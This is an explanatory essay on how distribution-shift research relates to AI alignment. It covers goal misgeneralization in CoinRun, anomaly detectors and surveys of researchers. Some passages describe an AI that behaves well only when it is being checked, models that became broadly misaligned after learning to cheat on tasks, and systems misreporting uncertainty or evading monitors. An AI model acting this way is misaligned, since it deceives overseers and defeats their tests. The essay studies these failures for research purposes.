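A pneumonia detector that relies on the lettering on an X-ray and an AI agent that has learned the wrong goal fail in similar ways. Each learned a proxy that matched the target during training but not later, so it is reasonable to expect some work on distribution shift to help with alignment. Varied training data seems to help with both problems. There is much less evidence for specialized training methods, and detectors of unfamiliar data did poorly when researchers tried them on an agent with the wrong goal.

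### When the proxy and the target separate

For the pneumonia detector, the target was disease and the proxy was the hospital an image came from. For an agent in a video game, the target might be a coin and the proxy the right-hand end of each level, where the coin always is. Training doesn't distinguish between different ways of getting the same score, and the proxy may be easier to learn than the target.

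The earlier example of two measurements that always agree applies here too. Suppose an agent has learned the goal

G = w × (reach the coin) + (1 − w) × (reach the right-hand end)

If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent with any value of w gets the maximum reward, so the reward cannot determine which goal it learns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) relate this to the work on underspecification by D'Amour's team in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They write that the agent will unavoidably learn the wrong goal if the training method happens to favour the proxy.

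A classifier that has learned only to identify the hospital is useless for finding pneumonia at a new one, whereas the agent can still jump gaps and dodge enemies but uses those skills to reach the wrong place, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because incompetence causes only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

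The contrast is not sharp. Zech's network identified hospitals almost perfectly, so it was arguably competent at the wrong task. Langosco's team accepts that the two problems are similar and that capability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier. But a classifier only produces a score for a doctor to read, while an agent with the wrong goal takes a long series of actions and uses its competence to achieve the wrong result.

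To make the distinction precise, the team compares two explanations of a system's path, τ. Either the system is an "agent" pursuing some reward, or it is a "device" following a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

meaning that the agent explanation makes the path more probable. The researchers tried this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, compared with about 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it clarifies the concept but is not a practical test for a modern AI system.

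### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and its 10 points were the only reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

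*CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13% of the levels with moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference of 3.63 points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Most of the coins it collected were probably just in its way.

Langosco's team also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall behind the coin or simply to move right. When they made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

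An agent can also learn a proxy that matches the target imperfectly. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed a key for each one. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. This case is closer to the pneumonia detector, which relied on a helpful but imperfect cue.

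The experiments used small networks in games, and the researchers set up the ambiguity on purpose. They show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but they don't measure how often this happens in systems people use.

### More varied training

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. In the WILDS tumour task, adding a single slide from the new hospital to the training data had a similarly large effect.

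Varied training did not always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco's team trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, then widened the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until that area was quite large. In both games, the researchers also knew which feature to vary because they had built the misleading correlation into the training themselves. Developers of a general-purpose agent would have to guess which of many possible proxies it might have learned.

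Could the specialized methods find the proxy for them? Langosco and colleagues suggest that methods such as invariant risk minimization might help, though they did not test this. Many of these methods look for features whose relation to the answer stays the same across domains. In the formal version given by Liu and colleagues, a reliable feature C and a spurious feature Z satisfy

P(Y | C, e_i) = P(Y | C, e_j) for every pair of domains
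P(Y | Z, e_i) ≠ P(Y | Z, e_j) for at least one pair

where Y is the answer and e is the domain. With data from ten hospitals, a method can notice that a style of lettering goes with pneumonia at some and not at others. In the original CoinRun levels, the scenery and obstacles varied, but the right-hand end predicted the reward equally well everywhere. It therefore passes the test for a reliable feature, and dividing the levels into labelled domains would not change that.

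If developers have levels where the coin is elsewhere, ordinary training may be enough, as the 2% experiment suggests. The specialized methods therefore have a fairly narrow role, mainly when the proxy is imperfect and developers have varied data but too little of it. On the hospital images in WILDS, these methods did no better than ordinary training, even with three labelled hospitals.

A different method looks more promising. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to the shortcuts that classifiers learn, except that the shortcut is in the reward the agent pursues. The method trains the agent on levels chosen to give it the most regret, where

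regret = best possible return on a level − the agent's return on that level

In a level with the coin in the middle, an agent that runs past the coin gets 0 points instead of 10, so its regret is 10. Such levels keep coming up in training until the agent learns to stop for the coin. The study found that this kind of training helps mitigate goal misgeneralization.

Using regret matters because training on the levels with the lowest return, an approach similar to Group DRO, can still teach the wrong goal. Suppose one level has a coin that no agent can reach. Every agent scores 0 there, so the level is always among the worst, but training on it gives the agent no reason to prefer coins to walls. Its regret is also 0, so the regret method does not prioritize it. The paper confirms that training for the worst return can fail in this way when some situations offer little reward to any agent. An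 idea from robustness research thus seems useful for alignment, but only with a change that work on the hospital problem would not have suggested, and with training levels where the proxy and the target differ.

### When the system can recognize a test

A more capable system could learn a proxy that developers cannot vary. For example, it might pursue the intended goal only when people are checking. Developers score behaviour by checking it, so this system would get the same score on every example as one that always pursues the intended goal.

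Weighting the examples cannot help, because the training data contain no unchecked behaviour. Developers also cannot simply collect labelled data from situations where nobody is checking, since labelling the behaviour means checking it. Disguised tests and unannounced reviews work only while the system cannot distinguish them from unchecked situations.

An X-ray model can also look better in tests than in use, because its test images share a cue with its training images. Images from another hospital will expose this, since the model is responding to the cue and not to being tested. But a system that recognizes tests may behave well in each new one, so further testing may not expose the problem.

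Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, proposes judging alignment by behaviour, because nobody can observe a system's "true internal goal" directly and it may not even be a coherent idea. On this view, a system that behaves well in a situation is aligned in that situation, and the question is whether its good behaviour generalizes. That behaviour must continue under distribution shifts, including a move from supervised to unsupervised work.

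The agenda applies this one account to Zech's X-ray study, the Uber crash and rogue AI. Its basic argument is that developers presumably would not release a system that misbehaved in training, so misbehaviour in use probably comes from some difference between training and use. Plaut allows for exceptions, such as rare faults already present in training and harm from several systems interacting.

This gives researchers a common vocabulary and testable questions. It doesn't show that methods developed for scanners will work on deception, because almost any failure after release involves some difference from training. Plaut also keeps the older distinction between systems that try to be safe but fail and systems that don't try. Hospitals usually need to worry only about the first kind.

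### Which kind of safety?

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, a survey by Liu and colleagues, covers only security, fairness, trustworthiness and democracy, so it does not give the general answer its title seems to suggest. Here, security means using AI to protect systems and data from cyberthreats, democracy means wide access to AI, and a trustworthy system is one that meets users' expectations in a way that people can verify.

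The link to fairness is strong and doesn't depend on analogy. If the domains in the first equation above are groups of people, such as men and women, and C is a risk score, the equation becomes a standard definition of fairness, which requires the outcome to be equally common in each group among people with the same score. A method that satisfies one condition can therefore help to satisfy the other.

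The link to democracy is weaker. Liu's team points out that choosing a small training set to stand in for a large one is mathematically the reverse of correcting a biased sample. Smaller training sets make research cheaper, so more people can examine advanced models, which may make AI safer. Each step is plausible, but the mathematics supports only the first.

These four areas don't cover what a system is trying to achieve. The survey's basic notation has an input, a correct answer and a model that predicts the answer from the input, with no actions or rewards. The CoinRun agent could take few resources to train and have no bearing on fairness or security. Trustworthiness comes closest to ruling the agent out, since users expect it to collect coins, but it did collect them on the original levels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge many other safety issues, so the omission is a choice of scope.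 Still, a reader who knows only the title could easily think the survey connects distribution shift to existential risk.

### Critch's one out of ten

In 2020 Critch, who had just written a research agenda on existential safety with Krueger, scored ten research areas on how helpful they are to existential safety. Out-of-distribution robustness tied with preference learning for the lowest score, 1 out of 10. Interpretability and accountability got 8. Critch called the scores "entirely subjective".

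Critch gave two reasons for the low score. Companies would mostly use progress in robustness to release more AI sooner, and researchers in the area seldom think at length about society or human values, which leaves the field "sort of collectively blind" to the consequences of what it helps to build. Critch scored neglect separately, and expected that score to fall from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 1 in 2030 because companies need robust products and will do the work anyway.

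The score of 1 out of 10 is for existential safety, which Critch distinguishes from alignment. Critch uses "alignment" to mean getting a system to do what a particular person or institution wants, and thinks this is inadequate for a world of many people and many AI systems. Someone could therefore accept the score and still believe that robustness helps with alignment. Critch also gave the area 4 out of 10 for educational value, because it can prompt a researcher to ask how a whole society copes with a changing environment.

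One critic questioned the first reason. Suppose a company releases a product once its reliability and speed add up to 10 points, and its current model has 5 for reliability and 3 for speed. If researchers add 2 points of reliability, the released model has a reliability of 7. If they add 2 points of speed instead, it has a reliability of 5. Robustness research then brings the release forward but also makes the released product safer. The reply was that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it is almost the only factor. On that view, a company waits for a fixed level of reliability, so robustness research brings the release forward without making the released product more reliable.

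The hospital cases partly support the critic. The hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis alarm cannot have been waiting for it to reach a fixed level of actual reliability, but they may have relied on Epic's own figures, which were much better than its actual performance. If so, better tests might have done more good than better models.

The same critic also objected, more basically, that developers can check a property only during training but want it to hold afterwards, which is the central problem of robustness to shift. Many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that its developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training. If they are right, the field is working on a central part of the danger, whatever its members think about society. Another reader agreed that companies have strong incentives but doubted that governance was so much harder.

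### The case for detectors

Hendrycks and a co-author make nearly the opposite case in *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They define robustness broadly, to include responses to unforeseen, unusual and highly damaging events, and use a formula from safety engineering:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In their scheme, alignment reduces the hazard, which is a model pursuing the wrong goal. Monitoring reduces people's exposure to the hazard, and robustness reduces their vulnerability. Work on distribution shift could therefore lower existential risk without correcting any model's goals. If it halved both exposure and vulnerability, the risk would fall by three-quarters. This assumes the three factors are independent, but a system that tried to avoid its monitors would both be a hazard and increase exposure.

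Hendrycks and his co-author have high hopes for anomaly detection, which flags data or behaviour unlike anything seen before. A detector could send an unusual case to a person, switch a system to a cautious fallback or block an action no system has taken before. An advanced detector might identify a rogue AI early enough for people to stop it.

They also give reasons to doubt that ordinary commercial progress will solve the problem. Tesla has used petabytes of driving data without making its cars fully robust. They expect that even a model with 100% accuracy on familiar data would be far from detecting anomalies reliably. Most detection research leaves the model unchanged, so it adds little general capability. This partly answers Critch's worry about faster releases, though a good detector might still lead a company to release sooner.

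The post also lists criticisms. A detector is no help if it detects a rogue system only once that system is virtually unstoppable, and detecting deception does not make a system honest. Researchers have also paid little attention to detecting something that is actively trying to avoid detection. The case for detectors therefore depends on how early they detect a problem, which researchers can test with CoinRun.

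### Do detectors notice the wrong goal?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one CoinRun agent with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, the expert, with coins in random places. They then tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins, where it could ask the expert what move to make next. They compared how often the agent got the coin under different methods of deciding when to ask, given the same amount of help.

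Five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next move to determine when it asked for help. In one, the agent asked whenever the probability of its preferred move fell below a threshold set on the training levels. All five did better than no help, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and hardly ever when the coin appeared in an unusual place.

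The team also tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal data look like and scores new data by how much they differ. It did better than the five uncertainty methods, especially when it received the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw image. But both versions only matched a method that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking also clearly beat the uncertainty methods, probably because it brought help earlier in the level.

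Better detection was possible in principle. The researchers trained two more helpers directly on the moved coins, which a developer could not normally do, and both did far better than the other methods. The helper that received the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other received only the agent's internal representation, and requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not. It had apparently learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation did not include the coin at all, so a detector that relies on it cannot detect that the coin has moved.

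A follow-up study, which Plaut describes in the agenda, changed the rules so that the expert took over for the rest of the level after the first request. Two simple methods did best, one using the threshold on the preferred move and the other asking at random at each step. More elaborate detectors, including Deep-SVDD and an ensemble of networks, did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Late requests may have done less harm under the new rules because the expert could go back for a missed coin, which would explain why the threshold method did so much better than before.

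Random asking at each step works because failed levels last longer. If the agent asks with probability q at each step, the chance that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q is 0.002, a successful level takes 100 steps, and an agent stuck at the wall stays there until step 1,000, the agent will have asked for help in 18% of the successful levels and 86% of the failed ones. In effect, the agent is following a rule to ask for help when a task is taking too long.

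That rule is safe only because standing at a wall does no harm. An agent with a dangerous wrong goal could do the damage long before anyone noticed a delay, and Plaut proposes a version of CoinRun in which reaching the wrong goal is fatal. The detectors' failure may also be specific to this kind of shift. Moving a small yellow coin changes few pixels, whereas standard tests of detectors usually involve more obvious differences. Google's eye-screening system in Thailand had the easier task of rejecting blurred and dark photographs. CoinRun is only one simple game, but a detector that fails to flag a moved coin is a poor choice for detecting rogue AI.

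### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Plaut and colleagues also have a theoretical result on permanent mistakes. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't find out which actions are disastrous until it has tried them. If one of two unlabelled doors leads permanently to a good outcome and the other permanently to a bad one, even a very clever agent can't be sure of choosing correctly without help from a mentor who knows which is which.

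Let regret here mean the gap between the mentor's expected reward and the agent's. The researchers prove that an algorithm can ensure that, as the number of steps T grows,

regret / T → 0 and requests for help / T → 0

so the agent performs almost as well as the mentor on average while asking less and less often. It follows a standard learning method in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones.

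The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. The CoinRun results suggest the second requirement is very hard to meet. Plaut also concedes that a misaligned system would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. The method is therefore meant as part of training, where developers could make the system unsure of its objective and give it a reason to ask, rather than as a way to catch a system that already has the wrong goal.

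### Language models

Plaut knew of no systematic study of goal misgeneralization in language models, only of demonstrations in video games. Such a study would first have to establish which situations are unfamiliar to the model. This is hard because developers seldom publish the enormous datasets they use for the first stage of training, and a situation missing from the later stages may have appeared in the first.

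There is evidence that training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which Plaut cites, found that language models that had learned to cheat on harmless tasks also behaved in misaligned ways more generally. The agent in CoinRun took a narrower lesson from its training than its designers intended, whereas these models took a broader one. A method that removes a misleading cue, such as a hospital's lettering, would not obviously help here, because there may be no such cue.

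A milder example is the effect of chat fine-tuning on models' confidence. In a 2025 paper, Plaut's team tested 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models that had only been through the first stage of training were well calibrated, but those fine-tuned for chat were not, and the more capable chat models were no better calibrated. The chat models still tended to give higher probabilities to correct answers than to wrong ones, so fine-tuning had distorted the information that a detector would need without erasing it.

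Language models can also act on such information to some extent. In another 2025 study, Plaut and colleagues gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. Telling a model to quit whenever it could not rule out harm raised its average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered its helpfulness by only 0.03. Only mentioning that it could quit raised safety by 0.17. The study did not include a prompt that urged caution without offering the option to quit, so the improvement may have come from the reminder about safety and not from quitting. It also did not test whether the models could tell a risky situation from one that was merely new to them.

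## Did people and opinions cross from one field to the other?

Safety papers are far more common at the main machine learning conferences than they were in 2021, but most of the growth came after capable language models arrived. Several researchers have counted these papers, but none of the counts shows how many authors came from work on distribution shift or directly measures the effect of a near-term framing. Surveys suggest that many machine learning researchers accept some concern about catastrophic risk, but they don't show where that concern came from.

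### Counting safety papers

Hendrycks hand-counted the safety papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Using a broad definition of safety, he found that they made up about 2% of a few thousand papers. He did not list the papers or give a rule for borderline cases, so it is unclear how many dealt with distribution shift. Some probably did, since robustness was one of the four headings of *Unsolved Problems*.

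*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives a lower figure for the same year. It covers 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put only 31 papers from 2021, or 0.7%, in the safety class. Two per cent of even 2,000 papers at NeurIPS alone would be 40, so Hendrycks must have included papers that the model put in other classes. These were most likely papers on reliability, which the model classed separately from safety.

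An earlier count, *AI safety* (2020), treated distributional shift and value alignment as two of 11 areas of a single field. That count would include a researcher who studies tumour slides from different hospitals in AI safety, but the later one probably would not.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object to equating AI safety with existential risk, partly because this may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and, together with references followed up from 11 influential papers, produced 2,783 candidates. They kept 383, leaving out papers that gave no clear safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use. The narrow-use rule would probably exclude a paper like Zech's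 on pneumonia detectors.

The 383 papers were sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrong labels and corrupted images. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as AI systems resisting correction, and included a few papers directly about existential risk. The second smallest dealt with distributions that change over time, though some research on shift, including a much-cited method for detecting out-of-distribution data, was in the largest group.

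The review shows that peer-reviewed safety research covers much more than existential risk. But some of that breadth comes from the review's search terms, which included "robust" and so brought in papers on robustness. The review also left out most preprints and the online forums where alignment researchers publish much of their work.

A broad field can still consist of groups that have little to do with each other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. Terms about supervised learning, including noise and outliers, formed one cluster, and terms about the safe control of agents formed another. This suggests that few papers dealt with both, although the two areas would use different vocabularies anyway.

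### Who writes with whom?

Co-authorship is better evidence of contact than a shared label. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used it to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 6,442, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, significantly more than chance would produce.

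Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker evidence of a divide. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two sides, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as dependence on a few brokers. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of it reflects a few people having a great many co-authors. They also measured the share of pairs of authors linked by a chain of at most five steps. It was 23.6% for two safety researchers, 16.9% for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and 15.0% for two ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. In addition, 51% of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists.

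The choice of groups is a bigger problem for studying the link between reliability and alignment. The safety keywords include "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution" as well as "existential risk" and "AI deception". Someone who studies only hospital scanners and someone who studies only deceptive AI could both count as safety researchers, and a paper they wrote together would count as work within one group. "AI in healthcare" is an ethics keyword, so a paper on shift in hospitals could count as a bridge between safety and ethics without any connection to alignment. The method would suit the question well with reliability and alignment as the two groups.

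### What became of the lead authors?

Pang Wei Koh and Shiori Sagawa jointly led WILDS. Koh is now an assistant professor at the University of Washington and works on "building reliable machine learning systems", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page. Schmidt Sciences gave Koh an early-career fellowship in 2024, in its "Assurance" category. Sagawa was also working on reliable machine learning near the end of a Stanford doctorate, according to a Princeton University talk announcement. The talk covered methods for handling distribution shift, including one that no longer tries to make a model's features the same in every domain. Neither biography mentions alignment or existential risk.

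Sagawa and Koh both worked on large models. Sagawa's publication list at Stanford University includes OpenFlamingo, a 2023 framework for training models that handle images and text, which Koh co-authored. This one paper shows an interest in the new technology rather than in its long-term dangers.

Percy Liang, senior author on the WILDS benchmark, had a grant for alignment research before the benchmark appeared, so he cannot have first come to the subject through WILDS.

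The leading figures behind *Unsolved Problems* continued to work on safety. Hendrycks, for example, co-wrote a 2024 paper, cited by Roytburg and Miller, on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. But he and Steinhardt were already concerned about long-term risk when they wrote the agenda, so neither of them crossed over because of it. Following the students who read the agenda would be a better test of the strategy.

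Two careers are also far too few to show how common such moves are. Suppose 30% of reliability researchers later took up alignment. The chance that two chosen at random would both have stayed is 0.7², or 49%. If only 5% had moved, the chance would be 90%. The careers of Koh and Sagawa are therefore consistent with such moves being common or very rare. Koh and Sagawa also had more reason than most to continue with the subject, because they were lead authors on a successful benchmark.

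### Which safety arguments did researchers like?

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study with 28 machine learning researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in 2021. The researchers read or watched introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. This was the overall order:

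| Rank | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | *More is Different for AI* |
| 2 | Vael Gates | *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* |
| 4 | John Schulman | *Frequent arguments about alignment* |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | *Of Myths and Moonshine* |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | *Current work in AI Alignment* |
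| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* |

The researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field. They repeatedly complained about philosophical arguments, speculation, a lack of empirical evidence and a focus on existential risk. This supports Hendrycks's guess that many readers would have dismissed a paper that discussed existential risk openly. It also suggests that he and Amodei chose suitable co-authors in Steinhardt and Schulman, who worked on both agendas.

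But the ratings measure approval, and a researcher could enjoy the posts without being persuaded or doing anything differently. One reader of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts spend little time explaining AI risk, and that an article on a different subject could have been rated highest. The posts might also lead to concern about alignment a year later, but Gates and Burns did not follow anyone for that long. With only 28 participants, chance could easily have swapped items with neighbouring ranks. The materials included no hospital case or benchmark paper such as WILDS, so the study is at best indirect evidence about the near-term framing.

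### How much do AI experts know and worry about alignment?

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 9% were AI safety researchers. The table shows how many respondents had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Little or no familiarity |
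|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Coherent extrapolated volition is the idea that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

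The last two rows are standard machine learning concepts, which help in interpreting the others. Empirical risk minimization means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training examples. Most of these experts must have done this many times, yet 43% said they barely knew the term. Some of their unfamiliarity with alignment may likewise be with its jargon rather than its ideas. For example, 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence.

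When Field asked whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 77% of respondents agreed. The safety researchers in the sample do not explain this high figure, since even if all of them agreed, so did about 75% of the others. Self-selection is a more serious worry, because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not answer.

Agreeing with that statement is also far from sharing the outlook of alignment researchers. In the same survey, 43% thought catastrophic risks from advanced AI were generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Many of them may simply think, as a hospital safety officer would, that a responsible engineer should consider the worst case.

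Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the alignment literature, because respondents who knew more of its concepts tended to worry more. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the terms.

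Field also tested the effect of exposure by giving each respondent one of four texts at random. The texts ranged from an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment to a baseline *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that a single well-chosen text persuades people. Years of work on a related problem could have a larger effect, but Field did not ask about that.

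### Two camps or a caricature?

The public dispute over near-term and long-term concerns has mostly been between AI ethics and alignment researchers, and reliability researchers have taken little part. It became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Other researchers objected that the letter drew attention to speculative risks and away from harm the industry was already causing.

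Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, describe the stereotypes of each side in this dispute. The stereotypical ethics researcher cares about inequality and bias, traces them to society, and complains that talk of extinction diverts money and attention. The stereotypical alignment researcher cares about extinction, regards the problem as technical, and complains that critics dismiss the risk without sound arguments.

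Bristow and colleagues consider this a caricature. They argue that even the usual labels, "near-term" and "long-term", mislead, since bias will remain a problem for the foreseeable future and an AI system people cannot control might do serious harm within a decade. Both groups also tend to distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh likewise think dividing safety research into near-term and long-term work may oversimplify it.

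The disagreement is only partly a misunderstanding. Bristow and colleagues accept that alignment and ethics researchers differ sharply on how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that this affects where each group thinks money should go. They also see a difference in values, because alignment researchers tend to count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers prioritize those who are worst off now.

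Reliability researchers fit neither stereotype. A misread X-ray is a present harm, but they have usually responded with a better dataset or training method, not a critique of how hospitals treat the poor. Being used to treating safety as a technical problem might have made it easier for them to move into alignment, but it might also have given them no reason to consider problems beyond the next benchmark.

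Alignment researchers may also have been hard to meet. Eight of the 17 safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), between March 2023 and February 2024, thought the field was too insular. Two of the eight criticized its relations with AI ethics. Another two wanted more contact with academia, since much safety research appeared only on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Publishing there is faster, but the work gets less peer review and misses out on talent in the wider machine learning community. A reliability researcher who read only conference papers would have seen little of it. The 17 were not a representative sample, though, and all of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously.

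### Did language models bring researchers to alignment instead?

The obvious rival explanation is that researchers turned to alignment because language models became capable and famous, whatever they had worked on before. The yearly figures in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* fit this explanation well:

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
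| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and conference papers take months to write and review, so a jump in 2024 is roughly what one would expect if ChatGPT caused it. If the share had kept growing at its average rate from 2020 to 2022, it would have reached only about 1.8% in 2026. Starting from 2019 gives a faster rate and a projection of about 3.9%, but that estimate relies on only nine papers from 2019. The actual share is more than twice either projection.

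Most of the new authors also seem to come from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers in 2026 whose text was available. The near-term framing was meant to reach such outsiders, but a popular new technology would probably attract them too.

Some of the growth may have come from more of the field working on language models, rather than from a change in researchers' concerns. The safety class covers frontier AI and misalignment, so it includes research on preventing users from tricking a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Researchers could publish such work without ever having thought about long-term risk.

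Earlier robustness work may have played a role, since the largest area of safety research at these conferences from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. But the conferences had only 105 safety papers of all kinds in those three years, compared with 2,113 from 2024 to 2026. The earlier researchers could have written only a small part of the later work themselves, although they may have taught some of the people who wrote the rest.

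The two explanations can also both be true. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021) announced the agenda more than a year before ChatGPT and already cited problems "introduced by recent large-scale models". A student who took up safety after reading it might have been responding to both the agenda and the models. Someone trained in distribution shift might also have found alignment worth working on only once capable language models existed.

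To separate the two, one could take everyone who published on distribution shift at these conferences before 2022, along with a comparison group of similar seniority from an unrelated area, such as faster training. Let R be the share of the first group who had written about alignment, and C the share of the second, each measured before ChatGPT and again a few years later. Language models reached both groups, so the extra effect of a background in reliability would be roughly

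effect = (R_after − R_before) − (C_after − C_before)

If R rose from 1% to 9% and C from 0% to 6%, the effect of reliability work would be two percentage points. The other six points of R's rise would come from language models, or from something else that affected both groups. If the gap between the groups opened before the end of 2022, that would be stronger evidence that reliability work had an effect, because ChatGPT could not have caused the gap. Even then, people who choose to study reliability may have been more worried about AI from the start.

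This comparison would measure the effect of working on reliability, not the effect of the argument from hospital failures. To test the argument, researchers could give new doctoral students the same list of open problems with a randomly assigned introduction, either about misread X-rays or about losing control of advanced AI, and record what the students were working on three years later. Asking people who had moved into alignment what first interested them would be easier. But their answers would depend on memory, and someone who now works on deceptive AI may remember an early worry about superintelligence more readily than a paper about pneumonia.
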